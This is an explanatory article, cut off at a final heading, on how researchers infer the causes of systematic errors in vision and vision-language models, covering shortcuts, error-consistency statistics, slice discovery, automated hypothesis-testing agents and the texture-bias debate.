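# Inferring why vision and multimodal models make systematic errors

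## Systematic errors and what would explain them

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, most often a label such as "cow". A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, usually an image and some text, and often answers in sentences. The mistakes of both kinds tend to cluster. For example, a model that labels animals well in general may do badly on animals photographed at night or in places missing from its training photographs. Researchers want to know why, partly because the fix depends on the cause. More photographs of cows on beaches should help a model that has seen too few of them, but will do little for a model that answers from the wording of the question and barely uses the picture.

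The cause of a systematic error is hard to find because nobody writes down the rules a neural network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the labels, and researchers must then infer the rule the model learned. They can study the model's answers, or they can measure and alter the numbers inside it. *How Do Vision Models Work*, a 2026 workshop at the large computer-vision conference CVPR, invited studies of such mechanisms by observation, experiment and theory.

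### The models

The convolutional network is the oldest design still relevant here. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine nearby responses into larger patterns. If an animal moves left in the picture, the responses to it move left too.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave up most of that built-in structure. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest version), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The patch vectors then pass through 12 layers in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. Each layer contains several attention heads, which let every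 patch collect information from any other patch, however distant, with weights computed from the patches' contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately.

The vector that leaves a layer is the vector that entered it plus the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they can read or change it after any layer.

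CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulled the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushed mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of candidate labels written as text, and the closest label is chosen. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. It can score how well a given text matches an image, but it cannot write an answer itself.

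A vision-language model (VLM) can. It joins a vision encoder to a language model through a small connecting piece, the projector, which converts image vectors into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, connected CLIP's encoder to a language model with a single trainable matrix. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, used the same plan at a very different size: an encoder of about 400 million parameters, a projector of 50 million and a language model of 743 billion, with training confined to the projector. (Most current VLMs, they note, update encoder and language model together.)

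In both systems, the encoder processes the image without access to the question. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. Rewording the question can therefore change how the language model uses the image vectors, but not the vectors themselves. A wrong answer may originate in the encoder, the projector or the language model, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

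### Errors, patterns and mechanisms

A systematic error is one that recurs on inputs sharing some property, more often than the model's overall error rate predicts. Formal definitions use the term "slice" for a subset of the data. In *Domino* (2022), a model has a problem with a slice when its performance inside the slice is lower than its performance outside by more than a chosen margin. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the slice with the whole population instead, which makes little difference unless the slice is large. Both require the slice to be coherent, because otherwise one could group all of a model's mistakes into a single slice with an error rate of 100 percent.

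In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 20.83 percent of new pictures from the same locations, but 41.08 percent of pictures from nine new locations in the same region with the same species. The extra errors have an unfamiliar location in common.

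A failure pattern describes which inputs fail, which wrong answers the model gives, and what makes the errors appear or vanish. The mechanism is the process inside the model that leads from an input feature to the wrong answer. People easily assume that the pattern reveals the mechanism. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts a mistake as a "spurious correlation" when the wrong label and a correct label for the image belong to a pair of classes that often occur together. For example, a model labels a picture "ski" when it shows a ski mask and the Alps but no skis. By this count, spurious correlations account for up to 15 percent of the errors that state-of-the-art models of the time made on man-made objects. A spurious correlation is a plausible explanation for the "ski" label, but the count is based on which labels occur together and doesn't test whether the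 model's answer changes when the Alps are removed.

### Three explanations of one mistake

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a tan cow on a beach, with the question "What animal is in this scene?", and answers "a camel".

The example of a cow mistaken for a camel is an invention that combines two sources. Beery and colleagues printed three photographs of cows with the top five labels that a commercial tagging service gave each of them. The cow in an alpine pasture got "cow" at 0.99. One of the cows by the sea got "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and the other got labels that included "mammal" but not "cow". None of the photographs was labelled "camel". The camel comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most photographs of cows show green pastures, most photographs of camels show deserts,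 and a network keeps its training error low by calling green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) later cited the real photographs as revealing that grass serves as a predictor of "cow". The three photographs do show a tagger failing, but they are thin evidence that the missing grass was the reason.

At least three explanations would fit the invented camel, and all of them involve cues. A cue is any property of the image that can help predict the answer, such as shape, texture, colour, background or written text.

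The beach may act as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where the model is meant to work. (Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule built on such a cue.) If camels stood on sand in nearly all the training photographs, a model could score well on those photographs by relying on sand alone.

Alternatively, the error may come from the cow's coat. Feature sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when one kind of feature changes, whether or not that feature is a legitimate cue. A coat is good evidence about an animal, but a model can give it too much weight. Geirhos and colleagues gave an image of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, and standard networks of the time labelled it an elephant. A model might label a tan, short-haired cow a camel for the same reason.

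The model may also have answered without identifying the animal, by applying a learned heuristic, which is a general rule used in place of the requested computation. Here the rule could be to name the animal that usually goes with the scene in the question. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in three VLMs that had to read a ruler in a video to work out a speed. Each model used one of a few round values for the ruler's scale, whatever the ruler showed.

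Three changes to the input together distinguish these explanations, though no single change is enough. Each entry gives the answer one would expect if the explanation in that row fully accounted for the error.

| Explanation of "camel" | Same cow, pasture instead of beach | Same beach, black-and-white coat instead of tan | Same picture, new question: "Describe the animal's head and back, then name it" |
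|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (sand) | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Feature sensitivity (coat) | Camel | Cow | Camel |
| Learned heuristic (usual animal for the scene) | Cow | Camel | Cow |

Swapping the background cannot distinguish the shortcut from the heuristic, because both depend on the scene. The new question can, because it asks for the inspection that the heuristic skips. That prediction is less certain than it looks in the table, because if the encoder has recorded the horns as well as the sand, a request to describe the head might also help a model with a shortcut answer correctly. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a model may be sensitive to coats because coats were a shortcut in its training data.

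### Why one set of errors fits several explanations

The central difficulty of the field is that different rules can lead a model to the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and all three rules would give the same answers on new images with the same arrangement. The network had learned location, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and accuracy fell to chance.

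Real error patterns are ambiguous in the same way. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports high error on waterbirds photographed on land and, in a separate dataset of faces, on African American people. The first error comes from a spurious correlation between bird and background, and the second from too few training examples. Both appear on an error chart as a recognisable group with a raised error rate, and either cause could explain the error on the beach cow.

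Accuracy on a whole task can be just as uninformative. Lee and colleagues ran a blind control, testing their models with and without the image. On a task about how much light surfaces reflect, one of their smaller systems scored 41.0 percent with the image, no better than without it. They think the visual information reaches the language model but is overridden by its expectations, though a system in which the information never arrived would get the same score.

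Some invented numbers show what kind of evidence helps. Take two explanations of the camel, the sand shortcut and the sensitivity to coats, and begin with even odds between them. A search through an existing photo collection finds that the model fails on most beach cows. Suppose one would expect this pattern with probability 0.9 if the shortcut were at work, and with probability 0.6 if the coat were, since many of the beach cows happen to be tan. By Bayes' rule the odds shift by the ratio of the two probabilities:

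0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Even odds become 3 to 2, which gives the shortcut a probability of 60 percent. Now someone pastes the same tan cow into a pasture, and the answer changes to "cow". The shortcut makes that outcome likely, say 0.9, and the coat makes it unlikely, say 0.1:

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Starting from even odds, this one image raises the probability of the shortcut explanation to 90 percent. Matching that would take six independent findings of the weaker kind, and six more images of tan cows on the same beach are hardly independent. If the model had still answered "camel", the odds would have shifted by a factor of 9 in the other direction. This calculation covers only the explanations someone has thought to compare. The learned heuristic also predicts "cow" in the pasture with a probability of about 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between it and the shortcut is 1, and the image doesn't help distinguish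 them.

This is why researchers build stimuli on which the explanations disagree. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this for nine candidate models of human vision, all networks that recognised handwritten digits well. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until one network detected a 7 but no 3 and another detected a 3 but no 7. Whatever a human observer reports, at least one network's prediction is wrong. A later study of face perception, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), compared six networks of the same architecture on three sets of images, which were sampled randomly, sampled systematically, or designed to make the networks disagree. One network matched human judgements significantly better than the other five, but only on the set designed for disagreement.

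A single well-chosen change to the input may not show which inputs a model uses. Khanbayov and colleagues relabelled the ruler in their videos of falling droplets so that, for example, each tick stood for twice the length. A model that measures speed against the ruler should then report twice the speed. If the reported speed doesn't change, the model may be tracking the droplet without using the ruler, or it may be producing a stock number regardless of the video. Relabelling the ruler by a larger factor cannot distinguish these two explanations. Enlarging the whole frame can, because the droplet then covers more pixels, which will raise the reported speed if the model is tracking the droplet but not if it is producing a stock number. They prove more generally that, if the output depends on each input through a fixed power, establishing that a system uses all *n* of its inputs takes at least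 *n* independent kinds of change.

### Three strengths of claim

"The model fails on cows on beaches" is a claim about which inputs trigger the error. Testing it requires error rates on a defined group of images and on an otherwise similar comparison group, using new images rather than those in which somebody first noticed the problem. The wildlife-camera study meets this standard well. Beery and colleagues also checked that the mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so a surplus of difficult animals probably does not explain the gap in error rates.

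The claim that sand makes a model fail is about which cue drives the error. Error rates on natural photographs cannot establish this, because beaches differ from pastures in light, viewpoint and much else. Testing the claim requires a counterfactual image, altered in one chosen respect and otherwise kept as close as possible to the original. Beery and colleagues partly achieved this by training and testing on pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. On uncropped images, excluding empty frames, the error rate was 19.06 percent at familiar locations and 41.04 percent at new ones. With cropping, the rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, which suggests that the background mattered. However, the relative increase in error at new locations grew from 115 to 140 percent, which suggests that something else mattered as well.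 Lighting, camera type and the strip of ground around the animal's feet all remain after cropping. The study therefore provides solid evidence that new locations trigger errors, but it does not establish which cue is responsible.

The hardest claim to establish is which internal process produces the error, for instance whether the encoder fails to represent the cow, or represents it and the language model discards that information. Behaviour alone rarely settles this, so researchers have to examine the model's activations, and the result can depend on the tool they use. Lee and colleagues examined a picture of a dog on grass as it passed through their 743-billion-parameter language model. They first used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer as if it were the final one. The patches showing the dog began to register as "dog" only in the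 middle layers, as though the language model were assembling the concept. They then used a Jacobian lens, which also approximates what the remaining layers will do to the activation. With this lens, the same patches read as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, which points to the vision side as the source of the concept. They favour the second account, and a simple classifier supports it by separating object from background almost perfectly when trained on the projector's output, before the language model has processed it.

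Even an accurate reading shows only that the information is present at some point. To show that the answer depends on it, researchers must intervene by disabling a component or replacing an activation with one from another run, then check whether the answer changes from "camel" to "cow". The result may not generalize far. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests mechanistic claims about a network modelled on the wiring of the fly's visual system, found that the circuits meeting a given criterion varied between trained copies of the network. It recommends that such claims specify the model family, the intervention, the way of describing the circuit and the trained network for which they hold. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that researchers also dispute whether any amount of such evidence could single out one mechanism.

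## Finding a failure pattern and stating a hypothesis about its cause

A model's answer counts as an error when it differs from the image's label. Labels can be wrong, so anyone who notices a cluster of errors should check the labels before looking for a cause inside the model.

### Whether the error is the model's

ImageNet gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels, although about a fifth of the photographs show more than one thing on the list. Earlier reviewers had therefore listed the acceptable labels they could find for 20,000 of its test photographs. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) ran a vision transformer with three billion parameters on this set and examined all 676 photographs where its answer was not among the acceptable labels. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so no reviewer had judged it. A panel of five reviewed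 these cases, discussed any they disagreed on, and decided that in 140 of them the model was right or the label was wrong. A second review covered the rest. Together, the two reviews removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes because the answer was correct or debatable or the label was faulty, leaving 378.

Some cases required research. In one photograph, the model called a yellow car a taxi, though there was no other sign that it was one. The panel recognised the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same car model with the same licence plate design.

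A second model and a second set of photographs gave similar proportions. Both models date from 2022, but the share of apparent errors that come from disputed photographs should grow as models improve. If a later model made half as many genuine mistakes and gave the same answers on the 298 disputed photographs, that share would rise from 44 to 61 percent.

Many label faults are concentrated in particular kinds of image, so they create patterns that random faults would not. Random faults would just raise the error rate everywhere. ImageNet has separate classes called "missile" and "projectile missile", which overlap so heavily that Vasudevan and colleagues merged them. Without the merger, any competent model would repeatedly "confuse" the two. This would look just like a systematic error, because the pictures would be similar, the error rate would be high and the wrong answer would be the same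 each time, but a search for the mechanism would be wasted. Gaps in the annotators' knowledge can have the same effect. Annotators who can't tell a bee from a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, will mislabel bee-flies as a group. One photograph labelled "bee" shows a bee-fly, and the model had answered "fly".

Of the 378 genuine mistakes, 64 percent were confusions between similar classes. Another 14 percent involved an object with no class of its own, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. The panel attributed 14 percent to spurious correlation and 8 percent to unusual examples of a class. It judged about 40 percent of all the mistakes to be "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong.

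The label "spurious correlation" was a judgement by eye that the surroundings may have misled the model. For some of these cases, Vasudevan and colleagues also found the ten training photographs that the model represented most similarly to the failing one. For a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the model called a shovel, all ten showed upright shovels outdoors. No other hammer in the test photographs was upright or outdoors. This is a good reason to suspect that the model relies on the object's orientation or setting. Testing this would require showing the model the same hammer lying on a workbench.

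The panel examined only photographs where a model disagreed with the label. If the label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the photograph still counts as a success, so such a review can lower the model's error count but will rarely raise it. For a suspected failure pattern, it would be safer to have reviewers who don't know the model's answers re-label both the failing group and a comparison group.

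### Comparing errors image by image

Once the errors are known to be genuine, a natural next step is to check whether another model or a person fails on the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure for this called error consistency. It compares whether two observers, human or model, were right or wrong on each image, and ignores which answers they gave.

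Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate observers agree most of the time simply by both being right. Suppose their errors were unrelated. If the first is right with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, expresses how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

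kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, 1 means the two always succeed and fail together, and negative values mean they tend to fail on different images.

Take two models with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90. Expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 86 percent of the images,

kappa = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

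Out of 100 images, the first model gets 20 wrong and the second gets 10 wrong. By chance, we would expect both models to get the same two images wrong, but an agreement of 86 percent means that they share eight errors. If both models were 95 percent accurate, the agreement expected by chance would be 90.5 percent, so an agreement of 86 percent would be lower than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues calculated kappa for people and convolutional networks that had sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. On pictures combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored no lower with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its designers had called it the best current model of the primate visual pathway. It scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with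 ResNet-50, so its errors matched ResNet-50's much more closely than they matched people's.

Later networks narrowed the gap with people but did not close it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews a comparison of 52 networks available in 2021. Those trained on the largest image collections recognised distorted pictures about as accurately as people did, but even the best network was only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

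In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data on the 52 networks to check how reliable these numbers are. They randomly drew a set of images the same size as the original, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa, then did this thousands of times to see how much the result varied. The difference between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's range of plausible values overlapped with its neighbours'. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, where any of the top ten except the leader could have been second. In their simulations, 400 images still left a range about 0.2 wide when the true kappa was 0.5. They advise using at least 1,000 images and aiming for an accuracy of around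 75 percent, because kappa becomes unstable when there are very few errors to compare.

Klein and colleagues also corrected the idea that kappa is independent of accuracy. In the worked example, even if the second model failed only on images that the first also got wrong, the two would agree on 90 percent of images and kappa would be only 0.62. On silhouettes in the 2020 study, accuracy averaged 0.75 for people and 0.54 for networks. A person and a network with those accuracies could reach a kappa of at most about 0.56, while two equally accurate people could reach 1. Some of the gap between human-human and human-network kappa may therefore come from differences in accuracy alone.

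Kappa can be read as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate observers, kappa would be 0.46 if one copied 46 percent of its right-or-wrong outcomes from the other and produced the rest independently. If their accuracies differ, the copying rate depends on which one copies. In the worked example, the more accurate model would have to copy 37.5 percent of its outcomes, or the less accurate one 67 percent, to produce the same kappa.

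### From shared errors to a shared strategy

Two models with a high kappa may still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two models use the same strategy, and compare this to two sorting programs that return the same list by different procedures. They nevertheless take the high values among convolutional networks as a sign that these networks use fairly similar strategies. They may be right, but a high kappa can also have a more mundane cause.

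Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 800 are clear and 200 badly blurred. Two models with nothing in common each get 95 percent of the clear ones right and 40 percent of the blurred ones, and within each set their errors are unrelated. Each model has an overall accuracy of 0.84, so the expected agreement is 0.731. In fact they will agree on 90.5 percent of the clear photographs and 52 percent of the blurred ones, or 82.8 percent overall:

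kappa = (0.828 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.36

This is as high as the value between two people in the 2020 experiment, even though the models share only a tendency to make more errors on blurred photographs. Wrong labels can inflate kappa even more. Two models that never make a mistake would get a kappa of 1 on a collection in which 4 percent of the labels are wrong.

Both problems have partial remedies. One can calculate kappa separately for images of similar difficulty, which would bring it down to 0 in the blurred example. One can also compare the wrong answers themselves, as in a 2025 variant that Klein and colleagues describe. If two models label the beach cow a camel, a common cause is more likely than if one labels it a camel and the other a rock. It still isn't certain, because a tan cow on sand looks a bit like a camel, and two different strategies could produce the same wrong answer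 because of that resemblance.

Inferring different strategies from a low kappa is safer than inferring a shared strategy from a high one, but it can still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a kappa of zero rules out a common strategy. However, people's attention lapses, and a person may identify a faint picture once and miss it the next time. Such errors lower kappa even between observers who use the same strategy, so the kappa between two people is a better benchmark for a network than 1.

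### Finding groups of failing images automatically

A kappa value doesn't show which images a model gets wrong, and researchers rarely find a pattern by scrolling through a few hundred misclassified photographs in random order. Slice discovery algorithms group similar failures. They need only the model and a labelled set of images, without extra tags for attributes such as weather or background.

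*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes PlaneSpot, a simple method for finding blindspots. Suppose a model misclassifies some photographs of trains.

1. PlaneSpot runs the model on all the photographs of trains. For each one it records the activations of the last layer before the output, and the model's confidence that the picture shows a train.
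2. It compresses each long list of activations to just two numbers, using a method that tries to keep similar photographs close together. Every photograph is now a point on a plane.
3. It adds the confidence as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight. This pulls the missed trains away from trains that look similar but that the model recognised.
4. It fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the points (a Gaussian mixture), and a statistical criterion decides how many clouds to use. Each cloud is a candidate group.
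5. It ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 50 photographs with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8. A group of 10 photographs, all of them errors, scores 10 and comes first.

A person then looks at the highest-ranked groups and tries to say what the photographs have in common.

*Domino* fits the same kind of clouds to CLIP's image vectors, each reduced to 128 numbers. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) replaces the clouds with a single boundary by training a simple classifier to separate the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction across this boundary points from typical successes to typical failures. CLIP places images and texts in one space, so the captions furthest in the failure direction can describe the failures without a person viewing the images.

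The choice of space affects which groups an algorithm can find. When *Distilling Model Failures* used the model's own activations instead of CLIP's, the boundary mostly reproduced the model's confidence. The model had fitted its training photographs perfectly, so the classifier marked all of them as successes, including those from the minority group that the method was meant to find. Features from another network trained on ImageNet worked almost as well as CLIP's. PlaneSpot uses the model's own activations, but researchers normally run such algorithms on photographs the model has not trained on, which avoids most of this problem. An outside space such as CLIP's could miss a failure that depends on a detail it hardly represents, because the failing images would be scattered across the space and would not form a group.

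MultiMon, the system in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023), uses this weakness of CLIP to find errors. Many systems that work from a written prompt first convert it to a vector with CLIP's text encoder. MultiMon searches for cases of "erroneous agreement", where two texts should lead to different outputs but have nearly the same vector. A language model then sorts the pairs into categories and writes new examples for each. MultiMon does this without generating images or videos, which took more than a minute each on some of the tested systems.

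The new examples caused failures in every multimodal system tested, and the proposed explanation is that all of them probably rely on CLIP to encode text. This hypothesis is unusually specific for one that came from a search for errors. If two prompts are encoded as almost the same vector, the later parts of the system have little to distinguish them by, so the text encoder is the obvious candidate for the cause. The shared errors do reflect something shared in this case. The near-identical vectors are the evidence for that, and the failures serve as confirmation.

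### Do people draw correct hypotheses from the groups?

To turn a group of photographs into a hypothesis, somebody has to describe what they have in common, and the description may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often such descriptions are wrong. They trained a small network to detect objects in everyday photographs and used *Domino* and PlaneSpot to find groups of photographs in which it missed an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, they drew random samples of its misses. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and described where the network does badly.

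The researchers then checked each description on a wider sample of photographs. They used CLIP to find candidates, confirmed by hand that these matched the description, and measured the network's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. The researchers found enough matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

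| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random sample of errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| *Domino* | 73% |

Only the difference between *Domino* and the random sample was statistically significant. *Domino* and the check both depend on CLIP, which may have helped *Domino* a little. Even with *Domino*, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, although the people who wrote them had worked with or studied machine learning. Plumb and colleagues had found PlaneSpot competitive with other algorithms, and often better, when they scored the groups against blind spots planted in synthetic images. An algorithm that recovers planted groups well may therefore not be the one that helps people most.

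Johnson and colleagues found no sign that tidier groups led to more reliable hypotheses. The number of photographs in a group that fitted the student's description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent for the two algorithms overall.

The reason probably lies in how the algorithms select photographs. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90 percent of photographs showing zebras with people. An algorithm that rewards high error rates can pick out the other 10 percent and present them as a group. Because every photograph in the group shows a zebra with people and the model got them all wrong, the viewer wrongly concludes that it can't handle zebras with people. Looking at the successes that fit the same description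 would expose the mistake, and several participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues asked for more photographs than they had been shown.

Three people viewed each group of photographs, and they also often saw different things. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30 percent. One group they agreed on was "broccoli on pizza".

Even if that hypothesis passes the check and the network does miss broccoli on pizza, it only describes which inputs fail. The broccoli might be too small, or half covered in cheese. The network might rely on a plate or pan that is missing from these pictures, or it might detect only the pizza. A hypothesis about the cause has to specify which of these possibilities explains the failures. Testing whether the cause is the cheese or the pizza itself requires counterfactual images, with the same florets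 laid on top of the pizza. The network should detect these florets if the cheese is the cause, but still miss them if the pizza is.

### Systems that propose a cause and test it

Image generators have made counterfactual images much easier to produce. *LANCE* (2023) starts from a photograph and a written description of it. A language model changes the description, and an image-editing model alters the photograph to match. In the earlier cow example, "a cow on grass" might become "a cow on sand". Making the changes in words keeps them to things people can name and makes it possible to try a great many. But the image-editing model may also change the light or redraw the cow's legs when it adds the sand, and the tested model's answer may change because of these unintended edits.

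*LANCE* tries out changes but, unlike later systems, does not revise a theory in response to the results. MAIA, an agent from 2024, uses a language model to plan experiments on a vision model, run them with image tools, and decide what to try next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, which adds a stage in which the agent must test its conclusion on new images before it may stop. SAIA can run the vision model to score an image, look up the real photographs with the highest scores, and generate, edit or describe images.

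In one run, SAIA studied a model that detects teddy bears. After a first series of experiments, SAIA concluded that the model gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate language model then used this conclusion to write two sets of ten prompts, one describing teddy bears in educational settings and the other describing them elsewhere, with everything else free to vary. An image generator produced the pictures, and the teddy-bear model scored them.

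If the conclusion had been right, the first set would have scored clearly higher. Instead, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, whatever the setting. SAIA narrowed its hypothesis from educational settings to interaction with a child and began a new series of experiments. The first hypothesis was an easy mistake because pictures of teddy bears in classrooms tend to include children.

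The loop can repeat up to ten times, though most runs stopped after two to four. A full ten rounds cost about three dollars.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach in the picture. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than MAIA's did, and the predictions improved with each round. SAIA's advantage was smaller when a language model judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. For the stronger dependences, the language model chose SAIA's description over a rival method's about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

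Another ten models depended on two properties. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both properties in four of them. For the other five, either property was enough, and SAIA identified both in one of them. MAIA failed on all ten.

The second kind of failure exposes a weakness in the self-test. Suppose SAIA concludes that the model prefers wooden benches. As predicted, the test pictures of wooden benches all score high, and the comparison pictures of metal or stone benches in parks and streets score low. Unless one of the comparison benches happens to be on a beach, nothing contradicts the conclusion, and SAIA stops with half of the rule. Li and colleagues also suspect that it stops too early. A hypothesis can pass every test derived from it and still be incomplete, because such tests are designed to catch false statements, not missing ones.

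SAIA also did worse on counterintuitive dependences, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the underlying language model's assumptions, which limit the hypotheses it considers. The model's instructions may add to the problem, since they list kinds of bias to look for and give a preference for surfboards on beaches as an example. The language model and the image generator both date from 2024, so newer ones might do better on this point, but they alone would not fix a test that omits the beach.

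In models with no deliberately planted dependences, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The scores rose and fell as these descriptions predict. However, a classroom is legitimate evidence that an adult is a teacher, and often the only evidence in a photograph, so CLIP may be sensitive to this feature without using a shortcut. The image generator may also draw less teacher-like people when the prompt puts them outdoors, so part of the difference could come from clothing or posture. Changing only the background in a picture of the same person would separate its effect from that of the person's appearance.

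## Cue preference and cue reliance in the texture-bias dispute

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two a network used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to separate these cues and concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) classify images mainly by texture. The claim became very influential, but other researchers then traced the effect to details of training, and some now argue that the experiment didn't measure what most readers thought it did. Many of the networks in this dispute are old, but the arguments about method apply to any study that alters images to find the cause of an error.

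### The cue-conflict pictures

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into black silhouettes and line drawings. The photographs covered 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck, with ten in each. People recognised the silhouettes and drawings much better than four networks trained on ImageNet did. The networks may need texture, or they may have failed only because they had not been trained on line drawings. Networks tend to fail on images whose overall statistics differ from those of their training photographs, a problem known as domain shift.

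They therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They chose 48 texture images, three per category. Elephant skin is easy to photograph, but a bottle has no characteristic surface, so a "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. An algorithm called style transfer then merged an object photograph with a texture image.

1. A network trained on ImageNet processes both images.
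2. From the object photograph, the algorithm takes activations that preserve the layout of the scene. From the texture image, it takes statistics about which filters respond together, pooled over the whole image, so they contain no information about where anything is.
3. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture has roughly the layout of the object photograph and the statistics of the texture image.

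The result might look like the elephant-skinned cat mentioned earlier. Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded the 80 pictures whose shape and texture categories matched from the analysis. They used only source images that all four networks classified correctly.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same 16 categories. They then calculated what the field now calls shape bias:

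shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula excludes answers that match neither category. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told a new group of people to ignore the shape and name the texture. The participants still gave many shape answers, which the researchers took as a sign that shape is very hard to ignore. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reanalysed those answers and found that people had named the intended texture in only 14.2 percent of cases, where guessing would give 6.25 percent. Perhaps people couldn't recognise many of the textures and so named the shape instead.

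The other control avoided style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues cut texture images to the outline of an object and left the background white, producing, for example, a car shape filled with elephant skin. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers considered the images harder to interpret, because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them, and reported the result in an appendix.

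### How training changes shape bias

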